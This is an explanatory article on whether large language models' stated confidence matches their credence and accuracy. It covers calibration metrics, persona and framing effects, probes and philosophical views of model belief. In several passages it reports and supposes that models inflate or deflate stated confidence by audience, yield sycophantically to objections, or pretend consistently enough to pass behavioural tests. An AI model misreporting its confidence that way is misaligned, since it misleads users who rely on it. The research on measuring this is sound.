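# Whether AI models' stated confidence reflects what they believe

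## Stated confidence, credence and accuracy

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can state how confident they are. A model may answer a history question and add that it is 90% sure, or finish some code and report that it very probably works. People use these statements to decide what to rely on and what to check, so they need to know how often answers marked "90% sure" are right, and whether the model would have said 90% to anyone else who asked. If the number is higher for an admiring user than for a sceptical one while the answers are equally good, the stated confidence depends on the conversation as well as on the answer.

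Recent models still overstate their confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 in a question-answering test but got about 82% of its answers right. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated confidence close to its accuracy on the plain version of the test and was mildly overconfident on the version with buried evidence. Such comparisons of stated confidence with accuracy don't show what the models believed.

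### Three quantities

*Stated confidence* is a model's statement, as a number or in words, of how likely its answer or work is to be right. *Accuracy* is the share of its answers that are right. *Credence* is a model's degree of belief in a claim, if it has one.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, set out two readings of credence from the philosophy of decision-making. On the mentalist reading, a credence is a psychologically real state that, together with the agent's desires, causes its behaviour. On the behaviourist reading, it is a formal construct that an observer derives from consistent choices. For example, someone who will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean the mentalist kind, since their evidence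 consists of reported numbers and repeated answers, and hardly ever of choices. They consider it plausible but unproven that models have such states.

A more behavioural approach looks for what a model's outputs on a case have in common. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a hidden belief from many responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability retains. The figure is over 90% for the best models and far lower for weak ones. A stated probability can therefore summarise the rest of a model's behaviour quite well, but it could still vary with the listener if a change of listener shifted all the outputs together.

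### One hundred questions, three listeners

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly under each of three framings. Its stated confidence averages 70% with a neutral user, 90% when it is cast as a leading expert, and 62% with a user who has introduced himself as a harsh critic. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Its simplest measure is the gap between average stated confidence and accuracy, which is 10 points for the neutral user, 30 for the expert role and 2 for the critic. Average stated confidence varies by 90 − 62 = 28 points across the framings.

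The figures are invented, but a real study found a similar pattern. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o science questions in batches of ten and asked the models how many they could answer correctly. The models expressed more confidence when playing an expert and less when playing a layman, but their accuracy was similar in both roles.

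Any two of stated confidence, credence and accuracy can agree while the third differs. In the example, if the model's average credence is 70%, the confidence it states to the neutral user matches its credence but exceeds its accuracy, so the model is sincerely overconfident. If its credence is 60%, its credence matches its accuracy, and the 90% it states to the expert is insincere. If its credence is 75%, the number it gives the critic is close to its accuracy but 13 points below its credence.

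For judging sincerity, the spread among the model's statements matters more than the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. A large gap may be an honest mistake about the model's own ability, and measuring it requires an answer key. The spread requires none, because it compares the statements with one another. The questions and the quality of the answers are the same in all three framings. If the model's average credence was also the same, at most one of the three statements can match it. The statement to the critic or the statement as an expert must differ from it by at least 14 points, half the spread. If the average credence was 76%, for example, all three statements are wrong about it.

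*Performed confidence* is the part of a model's stated confidence that changes with audience, framing or pressure when neither the evidence nor the model's credence has changed. If a model states different levels of confidence under these conditions, that is a sign of performed confidence. Stating the same level each time is weaker evidence against it, since a model could believe 60% and tell everybody 90%.

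The critic's figure of 62% is closest to the model's accuracy of 60%, but that doesn't show that it reflects what the model believes. A model with a credence of 75% that lowers its stated confidence for critics would also say 62%, and this would be close to its accuracy only because of how hard these questions are. If the model said the same things on an easier set and got 88% right, the expert's 90% would be two points too high and the critic's 62% would be 26 points too low, even though the model was equally sincere on both sets. Xu and colleagues' measurements show a similar effect, in which generally high stated confidence looks accurate on easy material. When GPT-4o gave its answer and its confidence together, its calibration error was 2.9 points on high-school biology, where it got 94.8% right, and 48.5 points on expert-level chemistry, where it got 35.0% right.

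### When a statement shifts

Suppose a user objects to an answer and the stated confidence falls from 90% to 60%. Three different things could have happened.

- Only the report changed. The model's estimate is where it was, and the model lowered its number for the user's sake.
- The credence fell for a good reason. The objection contained a counterexample, say, or came from a source with a strong record.
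- The credence fell for a bad reason. The user merely insisted, and the model gave the insistence more weight than it deserved.

Confidence is performed only when a model's stated confidence changes and its credence doesn't. If the credence itself falls for a bad reason, the model has made an error of judgement, but its report is sincere. *Sycophancy*, giving a user's view more weight than the support for it warrants, can be an error of this kind, though people often use the word for mere politeness as well. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) distinguish a changed report from a changed credence by asking whether a model that agrees with a user is accommodating them or has revised its answer to the question.

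They also propose judging whether a model had good reason to change its answer by the support available at the time, regardless of whether the new answer turned out to be correct. Credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, so a model that follows a normally reliable reference work into an error has still acted reasonably. A model that abandons a wrong answer after a bare "no, that's wrong" has improved its score by luck, because the objection came with no support.

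In the example of the 100 questions, casting the model as an expert gives it no information about any of them, so it has no good reason to raise its stated confidence to 90%. But the role might have inflated the model's credence too. A difference in stated confidence between framings is therefore not enough to show that the model is saying something it does not believe.

### Scoring confidence

An average gap can mislead. A model that states 40% confidence on questions where it gets 80% right, and 80% on an equal number where it gets 40% right, has an average confidence and an accuracy of 60%, so its gap is zero. Better measures use the individual statements of confidence. Suppose the neutral user's average of 70% comes from 50 questions on which the model states 90% and gets 40 right, and 50 on which it states 50% and gets 20 right.

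*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. With N answers in all and n in bin b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The expected calibration error (ECE) in this example is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.40 − 0.50| = 0.10. The muddled model from the previous paragraph has an ECE of 0.40, even though its gap is zero.

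The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, a wrong one at 90% scores 0.81, and any answer at 50% scores 0.25. For 40 right and 10 wrong answers at 90%, plus 50 answers at 50%, the total is 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.25 = 21.0, or 0.21 per question. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true credence.

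*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1. The 60 right and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,200 of them and the two tie in 1,000, so AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400 = 0.71.

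The table extends the example to the other framings, assuming the model sorts the questions into the same two halves each time. The last row shows a model that is equally accurate but states 60% confidence for every question.

| Framing | Stated on the surer 50 (40 right) | Stated on the other 50 (20 right) | Average | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral user | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.210 | 0.71 |
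| Expert role | 98% | 82% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| Critic | 82% | 42% | 62% | 0.02 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| Always 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The model that always states 60% has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score, which depends on discrimination as well as calibration, penalises it for that. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which every answer gets a confidence of 0.8 and 80% are right, but all the wrong answers confuse minutes with hours. ECE is again zero, yet anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every failure.

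Models with the same Brier score can differ in accuracy and calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both have a Brier score of 0.103, but Gemini is more accurate (82.7% against 76.0%) and Claude has the lower ECE (0.069 against 0.086). Stated confidence can still help distinguish a model's successes from its failures on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit, and its stated probabilities ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.714.

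People's confidence in a model's answers can be scored in the same way. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares a model's confidence in its answers with the confidence people had in them after reading its explanations. For one model, ECE was 0.104 for the model's own confidence and 0.264 for that of readers, who trusted the answers too much when given ordinary explanations. These readers were also much worse than the model at telling good answers from bad, scoring 0.589 on a ranking measure compared with the model's 0.751.

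### Why recalibration does not remove the spread

A common remedy for overconfidence is *recalibration*, which uses past statements and their outcomes to estimate how far off the statements are, then corrects later ones accordingly. In the example, subtracting 10 points corrects the figure for the neutral user. The same correction leaves the 28-point spread between the expert role and the critic unchanged. It turns the expert role's 90% into 80%, still 20 points too high, and the critic's 62% into 52%, which is 8 points too low and worse than no correction.

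An engineer can fit a separate correction to stated confidence for each framing. *DirEAG* (2026) does this for mathematical problems, using five prompts that range from cautious to highly confident. Its correction uses the same slope for all five prompts and a separate bias term for each. This can make the final numbers useful, but it doesn't make the original statements more sincere. It also requires knowing the framing in advance, which is rarely labelled in a conversation.

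A test with altered text suggests that a calibration correction partly carries over to new conditions. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that converting the input to capitals cut a model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on ordinary text reduced the error to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalized text reduced it to 0.116. The test changed the text rather than the audience, and accuracy also fell, so it is only a rough guide to what happens when the audience changes.

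Recalibration has another limit. Dey and colleagues prove that a correction that keeps scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. Such a correction can change the scores' values but cannot add information that the original scores lacked.

### Internal measures

If a model's stated confidence varies with the listener, researchers can look for an estimate of its confidence that does not come from its statements. There are three main kinds of these *internal measures*.

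**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers read the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, or ask the model whether a proposed answer is true and read the probability of "True".

**Sampling agreement** is the share of runs in which a model gives a particular answer to the same question. Answers can differ between runs because models usually pick their tokens partly at random. In Keeling and Street's example, if a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 runs, its sampling agreement on that answer is 95%.

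A **probe** is a small predictor that uses a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, to estimate a property such as the chance that the model's answer is right. Researchers train it on many examples with known outcomes.

None of these measures is the model's credence by definition, and they can disagree about the same answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining several facts. The average token probability of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72 but an ECE of 0.36. The ECE was high because the model had typically settled on an answer during its reasoning and then gave that answer's tokens probabilities near 1 when writing it down. A probe on the same model had a much better ECE, 0.10, but an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance.

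Agreement between stated confidence and an internal measure is also separate from calibration, which compares confidence with outcomes. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated scores with token probabilities for 30 models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 across individual questions. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised the stated scores and weakened the correlation further. By contrast, the invented critic described above lowered stated confidence, so the direction of such effects can't be assumed.

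### Early work, 2022–2023

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions if the prompt included the lettered options. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then measured P(True), the probability it gave to that answer being correct. These estimates were better when the model was first shown several of its own attempts. They also trained models to predict P(IK), for "I know", the probability of answering a question correctly, before any answer was proposed. On new subjects, these predictions still separated questions the model could answer from ones it could not, but they were less well calibrated.

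Instead of relying on internal measures like these, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence. They reasoned that token probabilities describe uncertainty about wording, so if a near-certain claim has many paraphrases, each one may still have a low probability. They trained the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to the share of problems of that type it got right. On new questions with several correct answers, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.374 for token probabilities (lower is better). On multiplication and division, token probabilities did better, scoring 0.104 against 0.155. Lin and colleagues noted that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated speaker without sharing the speaker's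 beliefs, though they thought this unlikely for a model that stayed calibrated across diverse questions.

By 2023, the models in wide use had been further trained on human feedback, meaning people's preferences between answers. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that this training made token probabilities less well calibrated, and that a simple rescaling corrected much of the problem. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that asking a model to state its confidence often gave better-calibrated probabilities. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.068 for stated probabilities and 0.140 for the model's own answer probabilities, and GPT-4's was 0.024 against 0.078. Asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each often helped more. On science questions, it reduced ChatGPT's ECE from 0.234 to 0.065. There were exceptions, including Claude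 1 on the science questions. The companies did not release token probabilities for most of these models, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten sampled answers, which means they were comparing stated confidence with how often the samples agreed.

Later studies limit what we can conclude from this. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models before and after such training and found the trained versions worse calibrated, including when asked to state a percentage. The trained models' stated confidence was also about 18 points higher, on average, when an answer was presented as their own than when the same answer was presented as the user's. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability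 after different preceding text. When only the bare question came before the answer, stated confidence ranked the answers better than token probability did, with an average AUROC of 0.702 against 0.568. When the prompt that had originally produced the answer came before it, token probability did better, with an AUROC of 0.757. Internal measures therefore depend on framing too, so researchers cannot simply treat one as a fixed standard for checking a model's stated confidence.

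## Four views of what a model's stated confidence reports

Researchers disagree about what a model's stated confidence reports, and therefore about what a performed statement departs from. There are four main views:

- The *readout view*: the model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and its statement fails to express it.
- The *self-evaluation view*: the stated number comes from a real but imperfect assessment of the answer, and many shifts under challenge are changes of judgement.
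- The *decision view*: a model's credence is whatever guides its choices, so a statement is sincere only so far as it fits them.
- The *role-play view*: there may be no settled credence behind the statement, because each character a model plays may have its own.

### The readout view

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models overstate their confidence because they fail to express information they already have. A probe could predict how often a model would answer a question correctly, even when nobody had asked the model about its confidence. The confidence the model stated varied along an almost unrelated direction in its activations. If this is right, engineers should repair the connection between the model's internal information and its stated confidence instead of teaching the model about its own limits.

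Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Wired for Overconfidence* by examining which parts of a model produce its stated confidence. Earlier work had located a model's actual uncertainty largely in the parts that support factual recall, so if stated confidence reflected that uncertainty, it should depend on much the same parts. In the small models they studied, it depended instead on a compact group of components that raised it for whatever answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether the answer was right.

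The format of the statement matters too. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that one model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it had to give a number. The model had some information about which cases were uncertain, since without any it should have done badly in every format, but its numerical answers left out most of that information.

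On this view, a model that overstates its confidence isn't necessarily being insincere. The view also explains why the listener might affect the number a model gives. If that number is only loosely tied to the model's estimate, the tone of the conversation can easily push it up or down.

The difficulty lies in the word "usable". Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that training a probe on answers marked right or wrong brings in information from outside the model. A doctor may hear the first sign of an illness in the voice of a patient who feels well and doesn't believe he is ill. In the same way, a model's activations will show that a question is about an obscure composer, and a probe trained on thousands of marked answers can learn that the model does badly on such questions, even if the model has never made that connection.

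The view therefore needs evidence, beyond a successful probe, that the model itself uses the signal, for example to decide whether to look up a fact or recheck a step. If a model does that and still says "95%", its stated confidence leaves out information it has. If the model doesn't use the signal, the estimate is only the probe's. Miao and Ungar also built a correction that alters the model's activations until its stated confidence matches the probe's estimate. This improves calibration, but because the correction relies on the researchers' probe, it shows that an engineer can use the signal, but not whether the model does.

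### The self-evaluation view

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) starts from a debate in neuroscience about how people become sure of a decision. On a *first-order* account, confidence is the strength of the signal that produced the decision, so a language model's stated confidence would be a readout of its token probabilities. On a *second-order* account, confidence comes from a separate assessment of the decision, which draws on partly different information.

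The difference affects whether a model can notice its own mistakes. If a single signal both produces the answer and sets the confidence, whatever leads the model to a wrong answer will also raise its confidence in that answer. With a separate assessment, a model can give an answer and then recognise that it is probably wrong. Kumaran and colleagues favour this second-order account. Their experiments indicate that models assess an answer as they finish it, store the result and retrieve it when asked for a confidence rating, and that the stored result contains more than token probabilities.

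On this view, the model's assessment of its answer causes the number it states, so the number is a report in the ordinary sense, even if it is too high. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too warm is still measuring temperature, and a model that states 90% where it should state 70% may still be measuring its chances of being right. Holders of this view can therefore accept poor calibration as long as discrimination is good, meaning that the model tends to state higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

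However, a model assessing its answer might be judging how well the answer fits the question, or how convincing it would look to a reader, rather than whether it is true. Answers that fit well or look convincing are usually correct, but a tempting wrong answer can also have these qualities, and that is when a warning would be most useful. For this view to hold, the stored assessment must track correctness on questions with tempting wrong answers too.

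The view also covers how models respond to objections. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that drops a right answer after an objection that gives no reasons is treating the objection like any other new information in the conversation, but giving it too much weight. They think the usual explanation of sycophancy, that training on human approval taught models to please, overstates the user's role. If models gave way only to please the user, they would have no reason to give way to other sources, and should stop when the user can't see the answer. The researchers found that models also adopt false claims attributed to other sources, more readily when the source seems reliable, and that hiding the answer from the user makes little difference. Training a model to resist its users may therefore also make it resist good evidence.

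This is a strong argument against the view that the model is deliberately seeking approval, but a weaker argument that its judgement changed. A model that learned to agree with people because they rewarded agreement might still repeat any claim in a prompt, regardless of who will read the reply. The study also measured which multiple-choice option a model picked, not its stated confidence, and a model could lower its confidence from 90% to 60% while keeping the same answer.

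Either half of the self-evaluation view could be true without the other. A model could base its number on a proper assessment of its answer, then lower the number for a harsh critic without changing its mind. Or it could honestly change its mind when challenged, but attach the same stock "90%" to both the old answer and the new one. Evidence about how models produce the number therefore doesn't establish what happens under challenge, or vice versa.

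### The decision view

A forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain but leaves home without an umbrella may not believe her forecast. The behaviourist view of credence defines how confident someone is by how they act.

Yamin and colleagues derive two conditions that a stated probability must meet if it is to explain a model's decisions. It must contain all the information about the outcome that the model uses when it decides, and the model's choices must shift in a consistent direction as the probability rises. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of kidney disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it, so the statements are perfectly calibrated. In separate conversations, the model orders a test for 50 of these patients, of whom 22 (44%) are ill, and for none of the other 50, of whom 8 (16%) are ill. Unless this happened by chance, an agent that really gave every patient 30%,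 and cared only about what it did and who was ill, could not choose like this. The model used information that it left out of its stated probabilities, and a calibration score would not detect the omission.

The condition about shifting choices excludes a model that states random numbers and also chooses at random. Such a model trivially meets the condition about information, because its choices contain no information.

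Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what a state inside a model would have to do to count as a belief. Experimenters can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, or by paying for forecasts under a proper scoring rule. A model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal states in ways they can't with a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the model, and set four standards that a state can meet to varying degrees.

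*Accuracy* requires the candidate beliefs to be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. Accuracy is not enough, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any practical list of test sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

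*Coherence* requires beliefs to obey the laws of probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when a claim is rephrased. A model that strongly believes the cup is to the right of the dog should believe just as strongly that the dog is to the left of the cup. Coherence can be checked without knowing which claims are true, but it is too weak a standard on its own, since a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be fairly coherent.

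*Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a method for reading its beliefs developed on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for the researcher's convenience. A model could track truth using different methods for different subjects, but researchers could not then read its beliefs on a new subject.

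*Use* requires the model to act on the state as an agent would act on a belief. In their example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple before going out in the rain, and it picks the umbrella. If a researcher alters the state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then picks the newspaper, that is evidence that the state was working as a belief. A probe for correctness has to meet the same standard before its estimate can count as the model's own under the readout view.

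Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs in language models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a more recent paper, gives some reason to think it can. It compared 16 kinds of output on each case, including probabilities, bets and yes-or-no decisions, and found that a single inferred belief predicted most of what the strongest models did. The paper adds that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

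#### Can the decision view catch a consistent pretender?

Suppose a model has a credence of 60% in an answer but says 90%. A tester offers it a bet that wins one point if the answer is right and loses four if it is wrong. The bet is worth taking only if the model's credence is above 80%, so a model that chooses by its real credence will decline, and its refusal seems to reveal that it is less confident than it said.

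Yamin and colleagues' conditions don't catch this model because they make no assumptions about its preferences. An honest model with a credence of 90% and a strong aversion to losing would also decline. A model that inflates all its numbers by one fixed rule can satisfy both conditions if the rule preserves their order. Its numbers then contain the same information as its credences, and its choices still shift in a consistent direction as the numbers rise. To catch such a model, the tester has to fix the stakes and assume that the model accepts them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* took this approach by stating the odds, the penalty for each error or the required probability in the prompt.

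A more thorough pretender takes the bet. If its credence is 60%, it loses an average of 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 point per bet, which gives it a reason to stop pretending only if it cares about points. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that passing their tests shows only that a model's observed behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an agent that holds the stated belief.

Whether this is a defect depends on what a credence is. For a behaviourist, a model that says 90% and acts on 90% in every possible situation has a credence of 90% and no hidden one. A mentalist has to say that the test has missed something. In practice, the bigger worry is a more limited pretence, in which a model adjusts both its stated confidence and its choices to its audience. Each conversation then looks sincere on its own, and only comparing the same decisions across several audiences would expose the pretence.

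### The role-play view

The other three views assume that there is some fact about how confident the model is. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt this. A *base model*, which is a model not yet trained to be an assistant, continues a text the way such a text would probably go on. To make a chatbot from it, a developer puts a description of a helpful assistant in front of the user's message, and the model continues with what that assistant would say. A different description produces a different character. They argue that it is "role-play all the way down", with no speaker behind the characters who has opinions of its own.

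They explain the idea with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't have to settle on one, because it can make up each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

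A model's confidence could depend on the character it is playing. Cast as a leading expert, the model gives the number a leading expert would give, and cast as a layman, it gives a layman's number. Each number may be sincere for the character. Asking how confident the model is apart from all its characters would then be like asking which object the chatbot really had in mind. This creates a problem for the idea of performed confidence, because if there is no credence apart from the role, nothing stays the same while the statement changes.

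On this view, a model can still be honest in a sense. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and that says France are the champions. It is playing a truthful character with outdated information, and it will give the same answer each time the user regenerates the reply, whereas a model that is making things up will give varied answers. A deceptive character may be as consistent as a truthful one within a conversation, but it has to adapt to what each listener knows. In their example, a car dealer misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, so someone who plays both buyers in turn can expose him. A model that overstated its confidence only to people who couldn't check its answers would resemble the dealer.

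#### Keeling and Street's doubts

Keeling and Street are more cautious, but their argument does not rely on role play. They consider whether credences, or degrees of confidence, best explain what models can do. A model that navigates a simulated building by typed commands and then describes the layout might have credences about where things are, or it might rely on patterns in language that suffice for predicting the next word. Probes show that activations contain information about which sentences are true. But that information could belong to a state other than belief, and a state that distinguishes true sentences from false ones need not come in degrees.

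Keeling and Street also argue that even if models have credences, the common ways of measuring them may fail. A stated number is one of many that the model could have produced. Sampling agreement depends on settings that the user controls, such as *temperature*, which determines how strongly the model favours its more likely tokens. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1, the share of runs with the more likely answer is about 84% at temperature 0.5 and 60% at temperature 2. Presumably the model's credence doesn't change when the user changes the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all tokens, but they know of no mechanism that would make the resulting shares equal to credences.

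Token probabilities raise a further problem, because they belong to words and credences belong to claims. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it gives these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "sure" | 0.20 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.10 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Unrelated words | 0.08 |

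If the credence is the probability of "Yes", it is 50%. Adding the other ways of agreeing gives 70%. But the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing add up to only 0.80, and dividing by that sum gives 0.70 / 0.80, or 87.5%. This figure leaves out "probably", which is surely relevant to how confident the model is, but there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "probably" with a 70% chance of agreeing outright. Rewording the question can change all these figures.

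These arguments show that credences are hard to measure in language models, but not that they don't exist. The point about random draws is also weaker than it looks, because a randomly drawn report can still be evidence of a credence. A single reading from an unreliable thermometer is some evidence of the temperature, and many readings are better evidence. Keeling and Street allow that a person with a given credence might report different numbers close to it.

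#### Does the role-play view prove too much?

People also sound surer in front of some audiences than others, and they respond differently to the same choice when its wording changes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* makes this comparison in defence of models, pointing out that human reports and actions also contradict each other, yet we don't conclude that people have no beliefs. If variation with context were enough to rule out a settled credence, people wouldn't have settled credences either.

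The role-play view therefore needs the stronger premise that nothing relevant stays the same when the role changes. With people, plenty usually stays the same. An actor who drinks "poison" on stage believes throughout that the glass contains water, and would behave very differently if he didn't. The question is whether a model has anything like the actor's belief, which persists while he plays the role and affects what he does.

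*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on both sides. The researchers fitted a probe that separated true from false answers in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and tracked its results through scripted conversations. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's results on questions about consciousness flipped with the side the model was playing. After a conversation in which the model played a mystic who described the power of chakras, the probe's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero. An internal measure can thus change with the role, just as the model's words do. But accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%, so at least for ordinary facts, some internal distinction between true and false survives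 a change of role. The probe's results also changed much less when similar content was clearly presented as a made-up story.

On an intermediate view, a real model could have a stable ordering of its answers from more to less sure without a stable level of confidence, and each character would turn that ordering into numbers in its own way. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model sorted the questions into the same surer and less sure halves for all three listeners, and only the numbers differed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found something like this in weaker models. Their decisions followed a common underlying belief, but the level of belief at which they acted depended on how the prompt presented the choice.

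A credence could also belong to a single run of a model. In the same study, models reasoned about a case several times and gave a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers on a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The written reasoning can keep a run's estimate steady, whereas the chatbot in twenty questions has nothing written down to fix its object. Shanahan and colleagues noted that a hidden monologue could fix the object in that game. They also limited their argument to base models and said that further training might blur the line between the system and its characters. The assistants most people use have had such training, so the role-play view may fit them less well.

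### What each view predicts

Four kinds of test could help decide between the views. A researcher can change only who will read the answer, alter the model's internal activity, compare its statements with its decisions, or reward it for accurate statements. The table shows what to expect if each view is right.

| Test | Readout view | Self-evaluation view | Decision view | Role-play view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
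| Change only the audience | The number may move, but the internal estimate of correctness stays put | Little change, because the model has learned nothing new about the question; a challenge moves both the number and the assessment | A shift in the number is sincere only if decisions shift with it | The number and the internal measures move together if the new audience cues a new character |
| Alter internal activity | Changing the estimate of correctness barely affects the number; a separate set of components controls it | Changing the stored assessment changes the number, even though the answer is the same | Changing the state that acts as the credence changes statements and choices together | The same change can have different effects in different roles |
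| Compare statements with decisions | Decisions contain information about correctness that the number lacks | The two agree, apart from a steady distortion such as numbers that are always too high | No fixed prediction: the degree of fit measures how sincere the statement is | The two agree within a role but not between roles |
| Reward accurate statements | Large gains, including in discrimination, that carry over to new subjects | Mostly a correction of level, with the ranking of answers little changed | Better numbers count as more sincere only if they also fit the decisions better | The model learns to play a well-calibrated character, and the gains shrink when a prompt cues another one |

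In the self-evaluation column, the prediction about audiences depends on the half of the view that concerns challenges. Someone who accepts only the other half, that the number starts from a real assessment, can expect a model to adjust the number for the listener afterwards. Unlike the other three views, the decision view is mainly a standard for judging statements, so a poor fit between a model's statements and its decisions would be evidence against the model's sincerity, not against the view.

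Results from rewarding models for accurate statements of confidence are the hardest to interpret, because the training may create the ability it was meant to uncover. A model with no estimate of its own correctness could learn from the rewards which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, much as a probe learns from answers labeled right or wrong. Its stated confidence would become more accurate, and it would look as though it had begun to report what it already knew. Gains that appear after very little training, or on subjects the training didn't cover, are better evidence that the estimate was already there.

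## How stated confidence changes with persona, tone and framing

A simple way to test the four views is to ask a model the same questions and change only the setting. If nobody proposes a different answer, the model gets no argument or hint that could justify changing its stated confidence.

### Personas

Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of persona on Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, using physics, chemistry and biology questions from high-school to expert level. One test compared a model's estimate of its own score on ten questions with its estimates for an expert in the subject, a layman and a randomly chosen person. The researchers measured the difference with an *overplacement* score:

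overplacement = (confidence for the role − accuracy in the role) − (confidence for itself − accuracy as itself)

If a model expects 8 right answers from an expert and 7 from itself, and gets 6 right both times, the score is (8 − 6) − (7 − 6) = 1. All three models had positive scores for the expert and negative scores for the layman, while their accuracy changed little between roles. The paper plots these scores but doesn't give the numbers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

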